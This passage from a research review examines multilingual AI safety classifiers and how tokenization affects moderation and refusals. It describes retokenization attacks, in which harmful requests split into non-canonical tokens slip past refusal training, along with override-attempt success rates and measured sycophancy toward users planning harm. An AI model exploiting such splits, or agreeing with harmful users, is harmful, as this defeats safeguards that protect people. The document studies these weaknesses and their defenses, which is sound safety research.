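WildGuard's training data is in English, while PolyGuard's covers 17 languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard lost almost nothing in Japanese, while ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard lost 8 to 12 points. On responses, the drops from English to Japanese were 7.5 points for ShieldGemma, 5.2 for Llama Guard 3, 8.3 for WildGuard, 2.9 for PolyGuard and 1.8 for Qwen3Guard. Despite its multilingual training, PolyGuard scored only 70.2 on Chinese responses, compared with 77.9 on English ones.

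ShieldGemma scored 15% lower in Japanese than in English, despite having an efficient tokenizer. Google built it on Gemma 2, whose tokenizer averages 1.6 Japanese characters per token, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's. WildGuard's score dropped slightly less, by 13%, although the tokenizer of its base model, Mistral 7B, is much less efficient and needs 2.4 times as many tokens for Japanese as for English.

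WildGuard scored 11.6 points lower in Japanese than in English at detecting harmful prompts, but it recognized refusals about equally well in both languages, scoring 88.6 in English and 89.7 in Japanese. It used the same tokenizer for both tasks, so the tokenizer can't have made Japanese unreadable to the model. However, refusals tend to repeat a few stock phrases, which makes them easier to recognize than disguised requests.

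### The same Japanese data on two base models

Kavumba and colleagues also translated WildGuard's training examples into Japanese and used them to train two new classifiers. They built one on Llama 3 and the other on Sarashina. The F1 scores were:

| Japanese test | Llama 3 (8B) | Sarashina (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 84.6 | 83.5 |
| Other prompts | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| All prompts | 88.5 | 88.2 |
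| All responses | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| Refusals | 87.7 | 88.0 |

These differences are too small to favor either model. If two classifiers disagree on 8% of 1,725 prompts, chance alone typically moves the difference in their accuracy by about 0.7 points.

Both classifiers did about as well in Japanese as WildGuard does in English, where it scores 88.9 on prompts and 75.4 on responses. With Japanese examples in place of English ones, they show no visible penalty for Japanese. Llama Guard 2, which Meta also built on Llama 3, scored only 64.4 on the Japanese prompts. It uses the same tokenizer, so the 24-point difference must come from the training, although part of it probably reflects Meta's different definition of harm.

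Kavumba and colleagues don't give token counts for the two tokenizers or name the exact versions of the base models. SB Intuitions developed Sarashina for Japanese, so Sarashina's tokenizer probably needs fewer tokens for Japanese text than Llama 3's does. If so, needing fewer tokens gave no advantage in classifying prompts and at most a small one in classifying responses.

The comparison can't rule out a tokenizer effect, because the base models also differ in size, design and training text. If Sarashina's tokenizer added 3 points and Llama 3's broader training also added 3, the two classifiers would get the same score, and the comparison would not show the tokenizer's benefit.

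A model made for Japanese can do much worse at Japanese moderation than a multilingual one. Kavumba and colleagues tested general-purpose models that had no special training as classifiers. Two Japanese models, llm-jp-3.1-13b and calm3-22b, scored about 68 on prompts and 32 on responses, while Alibaba's multilingual Qwen3-14B scored 81.0 and 75.0.

The training and test texts were also machine translations, which probably contain less slang and fewer unusual spellings than real Japanese messages. Even if the tokenizer handled slang badly, this would therefore have caused few errors in the test.

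### One base model with more languages

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, provide the opposite comparison, in which the base model and its tokenizer stay the same and the safety data changes. They work at NVIDIA, which had already trained a classifier on English examples using Llama 3.1 8B. They translated those examples into eight more languages with Google Translate, then translated them back into English. If the safety label had changed along the way, they discarded the example. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the result gave these F1 scores for prompts:

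| Language | English examples only | Nine languages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 86.6 | 0.3 |
| German | 65.8 | 85.4 | 19.6 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 84.3 | 18.7 |
| Thai | 58.4 | 83.3 | 24.9 |
| Japanese | 50.0 | 85.2 | 35.2 |

The classifier with only English examples did 20 points worse in German than in English, even though German has spaces and Latin letters, and it did equally badly in Chinese. Missing spaces therefore do not explain most of the loss. It scored another 16 points lower in Japanese, and the tokenizer may have contributed. A classifier without Japanese examples has to connect Japanese tokens to what it learned about harm in English, which could be harder if the tokens are small fragments.

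After multilingual training, the gap with English was 1.1 points for German and 1.4 for Japanese, so any lasting tokenizer effect on this test is likely small.

Joshi and colleagues also trained versions on 2 to 12 languages and tested them on 17. A version trained on English and Hindi averaged 79.1 on prompts. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised the average to 84.3, and adding eight more languages raised it by only another 1.0. The four-language version's safety data left out 13 of the 17 tested languages, so much of what a classifier learns about harm carries over to other languages.

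The test set in the table came from the same translation process as the training data, which may make the gaps look too small. PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX provide outside checks. PolyGuardPrompts, from PolyGuard's developers, contains mostly translated prompts, while RTP-LX contains toxic prompts that people translated and annotated. The final CultureGuard classifier was also trained on jailbreak examples and on examples adapted to local culture, such as a request for a fake Indian identity card in place of a US Social Security card.

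| Test of prompts | Classifier | English | German | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard's own | CultureGuard | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 84.1 |
| CultureGuard's own | PolyGuard | 86.3 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| PolyGuardPrompts | CultureGuard | 83.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| PolyGuardPrompts | PolyGuard | 87.5 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| RTP-LX | CultureGuard | 96.2 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 84.0 |
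| RTP-LX | PolyGuard | 91.6 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 76.7 |

The gaps are larger on the outside tests, but they are about as large for German as for Chinese and Japanese. On RTP-LX, however, both classifiers did much worse in Thai than in Japanese. Pre-tokenization rules that break Thai text at its vowel signs could be one cause, but Hindi has similar vowel signs, and CultureGuard scored 90.3 in Hindi. The base model's ability in Thai and the way people labeled the Thai prompts could also explain the difference.

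### Premiums, training shares and scores

If token premiums determined the ranking of languages, Qwen3Guard should do better in Chinese than in Japanese. With the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, an earlier model in the same family, the premium is 0.90 for Chinese and 1.54 for Japanese, so the same content takes 71% more tokens in Japanese. Zhao and colleagues also used far more Chinese examples. They trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples and, for the 8B model in strict mode, report these shares and F1 scores:

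| Language | Share of training examples | Prompts (RTP-LX) | Responses (PolyGuard's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 26.6% | 90.6 | 76.6 |
| English | 21.9% | 92.1 | 78.4 |
| Korean | 9.9% | 86.2 | 77.8 |
| Indonesian | 5.4% | 75.3 | not tested |
| Russian | 5.4% | 91.9 | 78.2 |
| Japanese | 4.8% | 91.3 | 76.9 |
| French | 3.0% | 90.8 | 76.8 |

Japanese scored slightly higher than Chinese on both tests, despite its higher tokenization premium and less than a fifth as many examples. Indonesian scored lowest, although it is written with spaces and Latin letters and had a larger share of the examples than Japanese. PolyGuard also scored only 74.6 on the same Indonesian prompts, so the prompts or their labels probably explain part of the low score.

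The ranking therefore follows neither the languages' tokenization premiums nor their shares of the training data. It seems to depend on whether the safety data includes a reasonable number of examples in each language. Japanese's 4.8% share still amounts to about 57,000 examples, most of which were probably machine-translated.

The definition of harm can affect a classifier's score more than the language does. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and counts controversial text as harmful in strict mode but not in loose mode. On RTP-LX, switching from strict to loose lowered the English score from 92.1 to 74.8 and the Japanese score from 91.3 to 53.9. An operator who chose loose mode based only on English results would miss far more toxic text in Japanese.

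Definitions also distort the Chinese averages. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 85.1 on Chinese prompts for Qwen3Guard 8B and 68.4 for PolyGuard. One of the three tests averaged is Alibaba's own collection of politically sensitive text, on which Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 and PolyGuard 48.3. Without that test, the averages are 83.4 and 78.5. PolyGuard's developers had no reason to train it on Alibaba's definition of politically sensitive text, so most of the gap doesn't reflect how well PolyGuard reads Chinese. Qwen3Guard's averages also use whichever mode scored higher on each test.

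### Thai, Burmese and the choice of threshold

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested classifiers in seven Southeast Asian languages, including Thai and Burmese. They left out Khmer and Lao because they found no annotators who met their requirements. For the general part of the benchmark, they translated 600 English prompts with responses using Google's system and had bilingual speakers correct the translations.

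Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision and recall across all possible thresholds. F1 describes only the threshold in use. The results on prompts include the following, with F1 in parentheses:

| Classifier | English | Thai | Burmese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 (84.1) | 91.6 (79.5) | 85.7 (69.2) | 90.6 (78.2) |
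| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 (68.6) | 85.4 (62.2) | 75.4 (32.6) | 82.5 (54.9) |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 92.2 (85.6) | 87.7 (83.6) | 78.4 (72.1) | 78.6 (72.2) |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 93.0 (85.1) | 89.4 (80.9) | 84.9 (75.8) | 87.3 (79.6) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 (68.1) | 83.1 (51.1) | 58.3 (0.0) | 71.3 (21.4) |

Tasawong and colleagues identify Burmese and Tamil as the hardest languages. The lack of spaces between words is a poor predictor of difficulty, since 19 of the 22 models with full results had a lower AUPRC in Tamil, which has spaces, than in Thai, which doesn't.

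OpenAI's moderation service flagged no Burmese prompts, and its AUPRC was close to that of a random ranking. ShieldGemma's F1 was 36.0 points lower in Burmese than in English, but its AUPRC was only 10.6 points lower. It still ranked many harmful prompts above harmless ones but scored them too low to reach the threshold. Tasawong and colleagues found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1, compared with the usual 0.5.

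An operator can correct this kind of error by setting a separate threshold for each language, without retraining the model or changing its tokenizer. A badly placed threshold may also explain some of the losses on WildGuardTestJP, since either that or a failure to understand Japanese could lower the F1 scores.

The two PolyGuard versions were trained on the same safety data but have different base models and tokenizers, much like the Llama 3 and Sarashina classifiers. The PolyGuard versions' AUPRC differed by 1.7 points in Thai, which was in the safety data, but by 6.5 in Burmese and 8.7 in Tamil, which were not. The choice of base model, including its tokenizer, seems to matter most when a classifier's safety data has no examples in the language.

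Another part of the benchmark tests local knowledge, using requests to promote things that people in a given country consider unacceptable. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC on these prompts was 56.7 in English and 47.4 in the local languages. Scores on this part are lower partly because fewer of its prompts count as harmful. Still, the classifier scored low even in English, so it would struggle with such requests even if every language had an ideal tokenizer.

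### Judging a response while the model writes it

Most classifiers run only on a complete response. A streaming classifier checks each token as the chatbot produces it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. Zhao and colleagues built a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that calculates probabilities for its three labels after every token of the response.

Training such a classifier requires a label for every token, but people usually label whole responses. The researchers found the point where a response becomes harmful in four steps:

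1. Cut the response off after a given token and have several language models continue it.
2. Check whether at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial according to the ordinary Qwen3Guard.
3. Ask a larger model whether the text up to the cut is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
4. Find the earliest token that passes both checks, and give that token and all later ones the harmful label.

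The system stops a response only after flagging two tokens in a row, so that one mistaken label isn't enough to stop it. In about 86% of the 813 responses tested, the flag fell in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the harmful content.

For the 8B model in strict mode, the F1 scores of the two versions were:

| Language | Prompts, ordinary | Prompts, streaming | Responses, ordinary | Responses, streaming |
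|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 92.6 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| French | 90.8 | 91.3 | 76.8 | 75.1 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 81.2 | 77.2 | 76.0 |
| Chinese | 90.6 | 80.0 | 76.6 | 75.5 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 83.9 | 76.9 | 73.0 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the streaming version's lower scores to its incomplete view of the text. That is plausible for responses, but it can't explain the drop of 10.6 points on Chinese prompts, because the streaming version reads the whole prompt before labeling it. A shortage of Chinese examples is an unlikely cause, since Chinese had the largest share of examples, and a difference in tokenizers can't be the cause because both versions are built on Qwen3. On the Chinese version of WildGuardTest, the drop was only 2.7 points. In loose mode, the streaming version scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on the Japanese prompts from RTP-LX (56.8 against 53.9), so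 part of the change seems to lie in which texts it labels controversial.

When a tokenizer splits a rare character into two tokens, a streaming classifier has to label the first token while several characters are still possible. This should usually do little harm, because the next token completes the character and the classifier can then change its label. The rule requiring two flagged tokens also prevents a single bad guess from stopping the response. A chat window can't display half a character, so the operator can wait for the rest of it without delaying what the user sees. Zhao and colleagues don't report separate results for split characters, so this reasoning remains untested.

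Problems are more likely when the chatbot and the classifier have different tokenizers. According to Qwen's documentation, the streaming classifier needs text in Qwen3's tokens, so the operator has to convert the output of other models as it arrives. But the canonical tokenization of a text can change as the text grows. With the small vocabulary from the opening example, the canonical tokenization of 美國 ("the US") is 美 / 國. If the chatbot then writes 會, the tokenization becomes 美 / 國會.

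By then, the software has already sent 國 to the classifier. It can replace that token, or it can send 會 separately, which gives the classifier a division that was rare in its training data. It could also hold back the latest characters until their tokens are certain, which adds delay. Pre-tokenization usually limits such changes to the current word in English, but in Chinese they can in principle reach back to the last punctuation mark. Most will affect only a few characters.

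Token premiums increase the number of tokens a classifier must read to check a response as it is being written. Zhao and colleagues compared the streaming version with an ordinary classifier that rereads the whole response so far after every 32 tokens. For an English response of 320 tokens, the ordinary classifier makes 10 checks and reads 1,760 tokens. At a premium of 1.54, the Japanese equivalent has 493 tokens, and the classifier makes 16 checks and reads 4,333 tokens, or 2.5 times as many. The streaming classifier reads each token once, so it reads only 1.54 times as many tokens for the Japanese response.

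### An experiment that varies only the tokenizer

None of these comparisons changes the tokenizer while holding everything else constant. CultureGuard held the tokenizer constant and changed the data. The Llama 3 and Sarashina classifiers shared their safety data but not their base models. A clean experiment would combine the two approaches:

1. Train several base models with the same design on the same text, changing only the tokenizer.
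2. Train each one as a classifier on the same Japanese safety examples, using sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000.
3. Test the classifiers on messages by native speakers, including slang, and report both F1 and AUPRC.
4. Repeat the procedure in Chinese and English, with several random starting points for each model.

For Chinese, the 14 TokSuite models already come close to meeting the first requirement, except that some of them saw less text than others.

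Varying the number of examples would separate a tokenizer that slows learning from one that limits what the classifier can learn. With invented F1 scores, the possible results are:

| Explanation | 1,000 examples: good / poor tokenizer | 50,000 examples: good / poor tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the amount of data matters | 70 / 70 | 86 / 86 |
| Poor tokens slow learning | 70 / 62 | 86 / 85 |
| Poor tokens cause a lasting loss | 70 / 62 | 86 / 78 |

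If poor tokens only slow learning, developers could make up for them with more safety examples, but they would need a different tokenizer if the loss of accuracy remains after more training. The English results would show whether a tokenizer is worse in general or only for Japanese and Chinese.

The test would also have to be larger than WildGuardTestJP to detect a small effect. If it had 7,000 prompts and the classifiers disagreed on 8% of them, chance would typically shift the difference in accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, so a real difference of 1 point would be detectable.

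## Refusal training and the tokens it was learned on

During refusal training, a model sees harmful requests only in their canonical tokenization, the division into tokens that its tokenizer normally produces. Developers want the model to learn what makes a request harmful, but it may also learn to react to particular token sequences. If so, its refusals would be less reliable when a request is split into different tokens, or into fragments too small to carry much meaning. Nobody appears to have tested this with harmful requests in Chinese or Japanese, so the evidence must come from ordinary tasks in many languages, refusals in English, and broader comparisons between languages.

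### One text, many token sequences

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, give a formal definition of tokenization invariance. For a text x, they define T(x) as the set of all token sequences that spell out exactly that text:

T(x) = {t : decode(t) = x}

A model f has tokenization invariance if, for any two sequences t₁ and t₂ in T(x),

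f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂)

Here f can stand for the model's answer, its internal state or the probabilities it assigns to the next token. The small vocabulary from the opening example contains the six characters of 美國會不同意 as well as 國會 and 同意, so T(x) has four members:

- 美 / 國會 / 不 / 同意 (canonical)
- 美 / 國 / 會 / 不 / 同意
- 美 / 國會 / 不 / 同 / 意
- 美 / 國 / 會 / 不 / 同 / 意

A perfectly invariant model would respond identically to all four. Each additional token that can be split at least doubles the number of sequences. A Bengali sentence typically has about 10⁶⁴ with Gemma 3's tokenizer but only a few thousand with Qwen3's, because Qwen3's vocabulary has few Bengali entries longer than a character. Ghosh and Jyothi left Bengali and eight other languages out of their main comparison, since a language can look robust just because the tokenizer has already split nearly everything.

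### Re-cutting ordinary questions

Ghosh and Jyothi tested three models in 27 languages, using math problems, reading comprehension and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They gave each model the same prompts in canonical tokens, in five random divisions and as single characters:

| Model | Average score, canonical | Relative drop, random cuts | Relative drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
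| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Random cuts hurt the larger model slightly less. Between the 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the drop shrank from 14.6% to 10.8% on reading comprehension and from 21.1% to 16.2% on math.

Random cuts usually make a text longer, so the extra tokens could have caused the drops, whatever the position of the cuts. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions using only divisions with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical one. Some of the results for Qwen3-8B were:

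| Language | Canonical | Other cuts, 0% to 5% more tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 | −0.1 |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 86.7 | −0.2 |
| German | 83.0 | 81.5 | −1.5 |
| Hindi | 66.9 | 62.5 | −4.4 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 | −5.3 |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 | −7.8 |

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that the gap largely persists when length stays the same. This holds for Hungarian, but the average loss across the 24 languages tested was 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 points for random cuts of any length. Cuts that keep the length almost the same may also move fewer boundaries, so the test can't show exactly how much of the loss comes from length. For Chinese, moving the boundaries lowered the score by only 0.2 points, or two questions in 1,000, and with slightly fewer tokens than usual the score rose by 0.5 points.

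They also estimated how well a correct answer in canonical tokens predicts a correct answer to the same question after random re-cutting. In Chinese, a correct canonical answer multiplied the odds of a correct answer after re-cutting by about 112, compared with 30 in English, 15 in Italian and 9 in Basque. This agrees with the earlier finding that Qwen2.5-7B lost little accuracy when it received Chinese as single characters.

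Ghosh and Jyothi publish no table of task scores for Japanese, but they included it in a retrieval test. They used the model's internal state at the end of each sentence to represent the sentence's meaning, then checked whether the closest match in another language was the correct translation. Splitting the text into characters reduced accuracy less in Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in most languages. Thai was the most sensitive to this in all three models.

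Chinese may hold up well because its characters usually mean something by themselves. Splitting 國會 ("Congress") leaves 國 ("country") and 會 ("assembly"), while the individual letters of an English or Thai word have no meaning. Training may also expose models to more varied splits of Chinese words. If a tokenizer merges 美國 before 國會, the word 國會 is one token at the start of a sentence but is split across two tokens after 美. Spaces largely prevent this in English. Neither explanation has been tested, but both would make Chinese refusals less dependent on exact tokens than the argument about tokenization assumes.

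### The refusal signal inside a model

Splitting a harmful request into unusual tokens can make a model less likely to refuse it, even though the text stays the same. According to Ghosh and Jyothi, researchers have demonstrated this only in English.

These experiments reveal a weakness in refusal training, but they don't measure how often refusals fail in everyday use, because ordinary chatbot users always send canonical tokens. The problem matters for open models and for services that accept tokens directly. Unusual token splits can also arise without bad intent, when a developer changes a model's tokenizer after training.

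Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, looked for the cause inside OLMo-2-7B, an open model. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. One probe learned to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and another to identify which of six topics a harmful request was about. Both learned from canonical tokens only. On 63 harmful requests that the probes had not seen before, the results were:

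| Tokens | Request identified as harmful | Topic identified |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random cuts | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Cuts selected for weakening refusal | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would have scored 35%. The selected cuts damaged the topic no more than random cuts did, but they removed much more of the signal that the request was harmful. The model therefore still has enough information to answer the request, but the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal is weak.

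To test whether this signal matters, Wolf and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests. They then added this difference to the model's state while it answered 80 re-cut requests that had previously received unsafe answers. The model now refused 78.7% of them and gave unsafe answers to 5.0%. With a random change of the same size, it still gave unsafe answers to 92.5%. The model's ability to refuse was therefore intact, but the re-cut requests had failed to trigger it. Adding the difference also made the model refuse 55% of harmless requests, so it isn't a usable defense.

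This result suggests that a model can score nearly as well in Japanese as in English on knowledge questions and still have weaker refusals in Japanese, so reading ability and refusals have to be tested separately.

### Training a model on many cuts

Developers can try to make a model less sensitive by training it on several tokenizations of the same text. Ghosh and Jyothi did this with Qwen3-8B and 1,116 English science questions. Some versions of the training set contained 30 copies of each question, and the average scores across languages were:

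| Training | Canonical | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 |
| 30 identical copies, canonical | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| 30 copies with varied cuts | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |

The average across languages improved, although the training questions were all in English. Ghosh and Jyothi call the method an effective mitigation, but most of the improvement also appeared with identical copies. The model did not become less sensitive to random cuts, as the gap between canonical tokens and random cuts grew slightly, from 6.5 to 7.0 points.

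Wolf and colleagues used a different method, consistency training, which teaches a model to behave on re-cut prompts as it already does on canonical ones:

1. A frozen copy of the model reads a prompt in canonical tokens and writes an answer.
2. The copy in training reads the same prompt in canonical tokens and in eight random divisions.
3. For each division, the researchers measure how far its predictions for the answer differ from those of the frozen copy.
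4. They adjust the copy in training to reduce the difference on the canonical prompt and on the two divisions with the largest differences.

One version measures the difference at each position in the answer with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

difference = sum over possible next tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the frozen copy's probability for a token and q is the other copy's. Suppose only two openings are possible, a refusal and a helpful reply, and the frozen copy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the other copy gives 30% and 70%, the difference is 0.79. If it gives 85% and 15%, the difference is 0.01. Training therefore pushes the model back toward refusing without anyone labeling the request as harmful.

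The method re-cuts only the prompt and keeps the answer in its canonical tokens. If the answer had two equally likely divisions, the model would have to split its probability between them, which would raise the lowest loss it could reach by log 2, or 0.69. The model would also learn to write in non-canonical tokens. In one comparison, 42% of the tokens the model wrote were non-canonical when the researchers also re-cut the answers heavily, compared with less than 0.1% when they re-cut only the prompt.

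The next table shows how each kind of training affected OLMo-2-7B. The last three columns give its scores on tests of knowledge, math and following instructions, then the change in points after each kind of training. The safe requests resemble harmful ones, so a model can easily refuse them by mistake.

| Training | Unsafe answers to re-cut harmful requests | Safe requests refused | Knowledge | Math | Instructions |
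|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | 59.7 | 82.3 | 68.2 |
| Own answers, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| Prewritten answers and refusals, re-cut prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
| Consistency training | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |

Consistency training nearly eliminated the unsafe answers without making the model much more likely to refuse safe requests. It also restored the internal signal, with the probe from before the training identifying 92.1% of the re-cut requests as harmful, up from 31.7%. A program judged which answers were unsafe, but a hand check of 56 answers it had flagged in an earlier run found that only 39 were harmful. The true rates of unsafe answers are therefore probably lower than the table shows, both before and after training.

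The side effects were worse for smaller models. Llama 3.2 3B lost 21.6 points on following instructions, and the share of safe requests it refused rose from 6% to 19%. Gemma 3 4B lost 54.1 points in math under a variant that matches the model's internal states instead of its predictions. An operator would have to weigh these side effects against protection from a problem that ordinary users can't cause.

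Training for robustness to tokenization needed harmful prompts to work well. When Wolf and colleagues used only harmless prompts, unsafe answers fell only from 40.0% to 31.5%, and the probe detected just a third of the re-cut requests. All their prompts were in English, so it is unclear whether the protection would carry over to Japanese or whether developers would need harmful Japanese prompts too.

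### Agreeing with users in 38 languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that tokenization weakens safety training. The study tested six open models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or plan to do harm. The researchers wrote 150 prompts on each of 33 topics and translated them, which gave 4,950 prompts per language and about 1.1 million tests.

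The models didn't write anything. Each prompt came with two fixed answers, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. In one example, a user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks for agreement that taxation is theft. The researchers calculated the average log-probability of each answer's tokens:

score = (1 / number of tokens) × sum of log P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

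If the agreeing answer had the higher score, they counted the model as sycophantic. This avoids having to judge clumsy writing in languages a model barely knows. They divided the languages into three groups by how much training data is available:

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
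| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The zero-shot group contains languages that hardly appear in the data used to train models to follow instructions. It includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese, as well as Assamese and Odia, which are written with spaces. Chinese, Japanese and Thai are in the high-resource group. Scripts without spaces are therefore at both ends of the ranking.

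Shah and colleagues also found that in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, languages with higher fertility had more sycophancy. They argue that refusals fail because the text is too fragmented. But they calculated fertility as tokens per space-delimited word, which inflates it in scripts without spaces. Languages written without spaces include both safer and less safe ones, so the error could make the correlation look weaker or stronger than it is.

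A correlation also can't show that fragmentation causes the agreement. Shah and colleagues say they have causal evidence because Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M did well in Indian languages that their tokenizers handle efficiently, but much worse in Khmer and Lao. Both models also had training data aimed at those Indian languages, and elsewhere in the paper Shah and colleagues use this to explain the result, writing that "training data coverage, not model size, is the operative variable". Tokenizer efficiency and training data varied together in their comparison, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

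The forced choice also makes the rates hard to interpret, because a model that can't distinguish the answers would pick the agreeing one about half the time. Most of the zero-shot rates lie between 45% and 57%. Mistral 7B's rise from 28% to 57% might reflect a real shift toward agreement, or only a failure to distinguish the answers. Chance alone can't explain all the rates, since several models chose agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

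Tokenization can also affect the score. Suppose each character of a disagreeing answer is one token with a probability of 25%. The average log probability per token is log 0.25, or −1.39. In the agreeing answer, each character has a probability of only 20% but takes three byte tokens, and the last two are almost certain once the first is known. The average is then about log 0.20 / 3, or −0.54, so the agreeing answer scores higher even though each of its characters is less likely. Usually both answers would contain about as many split characters and the effect would mostly cancel out, but it could create a link between fertility and measured sycophancy that doesn't reflect a greater tendency to agree.

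In another analysis, Shah and colleagues found that data availability, language family and script together explained far more of the variation in sycophancy than data availability alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share explained rose from 32% to 61%. But 13 of the 18 scripts are each used by only one language in the sample. The statistical model can fit each of those languages exactly by adjusting the value for its script, so much of the increase would have appeared with any data.

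Scarce safety data would produce a similar pattern even if tokenization had no effect. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications that found a persistent and growing language gap in safety research. *MPO* (2025) used 100 translated questions to measure how much more strongly models favored safe answers than unsafe ones, and found a smaller margin in languages with less data. Those languages usually have worse tokenization too, so this result fits either explanation.

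*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that prompting models in Japanese made them safer than prompting them in English. The study used a board-game simulation with fictional countries, so it is weak evidence about refusals, but it shows that more tokens for the same content don't always go with riskier behavior.

### Safeguards in Japanese, Mandarin and Cantonese

Government institutes have tested how chatbots answer in these languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada jointly tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. They used translated prompts about privacy, intellectual property and crime, plus prompts designed to override a model's instructions. People then judged whether each answer was acceptable, which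 could be a refusal or a harmless reply.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The rates in other languages were generally slightly lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. On privacy, however, the English rate was 8 points lower than the best other language's for one model and 14 points lower for the other.

The gap between Japanese and English results varied greatly between tests. On 48 questions about private and sensitive information, automated scoring rated one model's answers acceptable 91.7% of the time in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one question. Override attempts succeeded against the same model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, they succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

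A general difficulty with Japanese tokens would probably show up in both kinds of test. The second model's 10-point gap is also similar to the gap in French, where both models did 8 to 10 points worse than in English on the override attempts, even though French has spaces, Latin letters and plenty of training data. The other model's 37-point gap is much larger. Tokenization may have contributed to it, but so may a lack of Japanese examples in that model's safety training. The institutes didn't publish which model was which, so nobody outside the project can compare the results with the models' tokenizers.

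In Mandarin, the models gave acceptable responses to 65% and 67% of the override attempts, and refused 44% and 23% of the prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property. These rates are far below the 95% set out in Chinese documents for questions a model should refuse, but some of the prompts were harmless, and an answer could be acceptable without being a refusal. Both models refused more often in English. The Australian team found that a model sometimes refused in one language and answered directly in the other, and attributed many of the differences to the content of the answers rather than to disagreements between annotators.

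Cantonese looked better, with a rate of unacceptable answers not significantly different from that in English. But the Cantonese test covered only private and sensitive information and intellectual property, leaving out the override attempts, which the models handled worst in most languages. The models also rarely answered entirely in Cantonese. One wrote 50% of its answers in English and 42% in Mandarin, while the other wrote 43% in Mandarin and 42% in a mixture of Mandarin and Cantonese. The test therefore shows that the models often recognized harmful requests in Cantonese, but it hardly measures how safely they write in Cantonese.

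Language switching also complicates the Japanese results. On the largest set of Japanese prompts, one model wrote 62% of its outputs in English. A refusal in English still counts as a refusal, although a Japanese user might not be able to read the explanation.

The project also compared human judgments with those of a language model acting as a judge. In Japanese, the two disagreed on 18.9% of answers, the highest rate of any language. The detailed figures for 400 Japanese prompts allow a calculation of precision and recall:

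| Model tested | Unacceptable, according to people | Of these, flagged by the judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 50.6% | 100% |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 36.7% | 100% |

The judge never flagged an answer that the annotators accepted, but it missed more than half of the unacceptable answers overall. Across all languages, many of the disagreements involved answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The annotators could see the judge's decision before making their own, which may have inflated the agreement.

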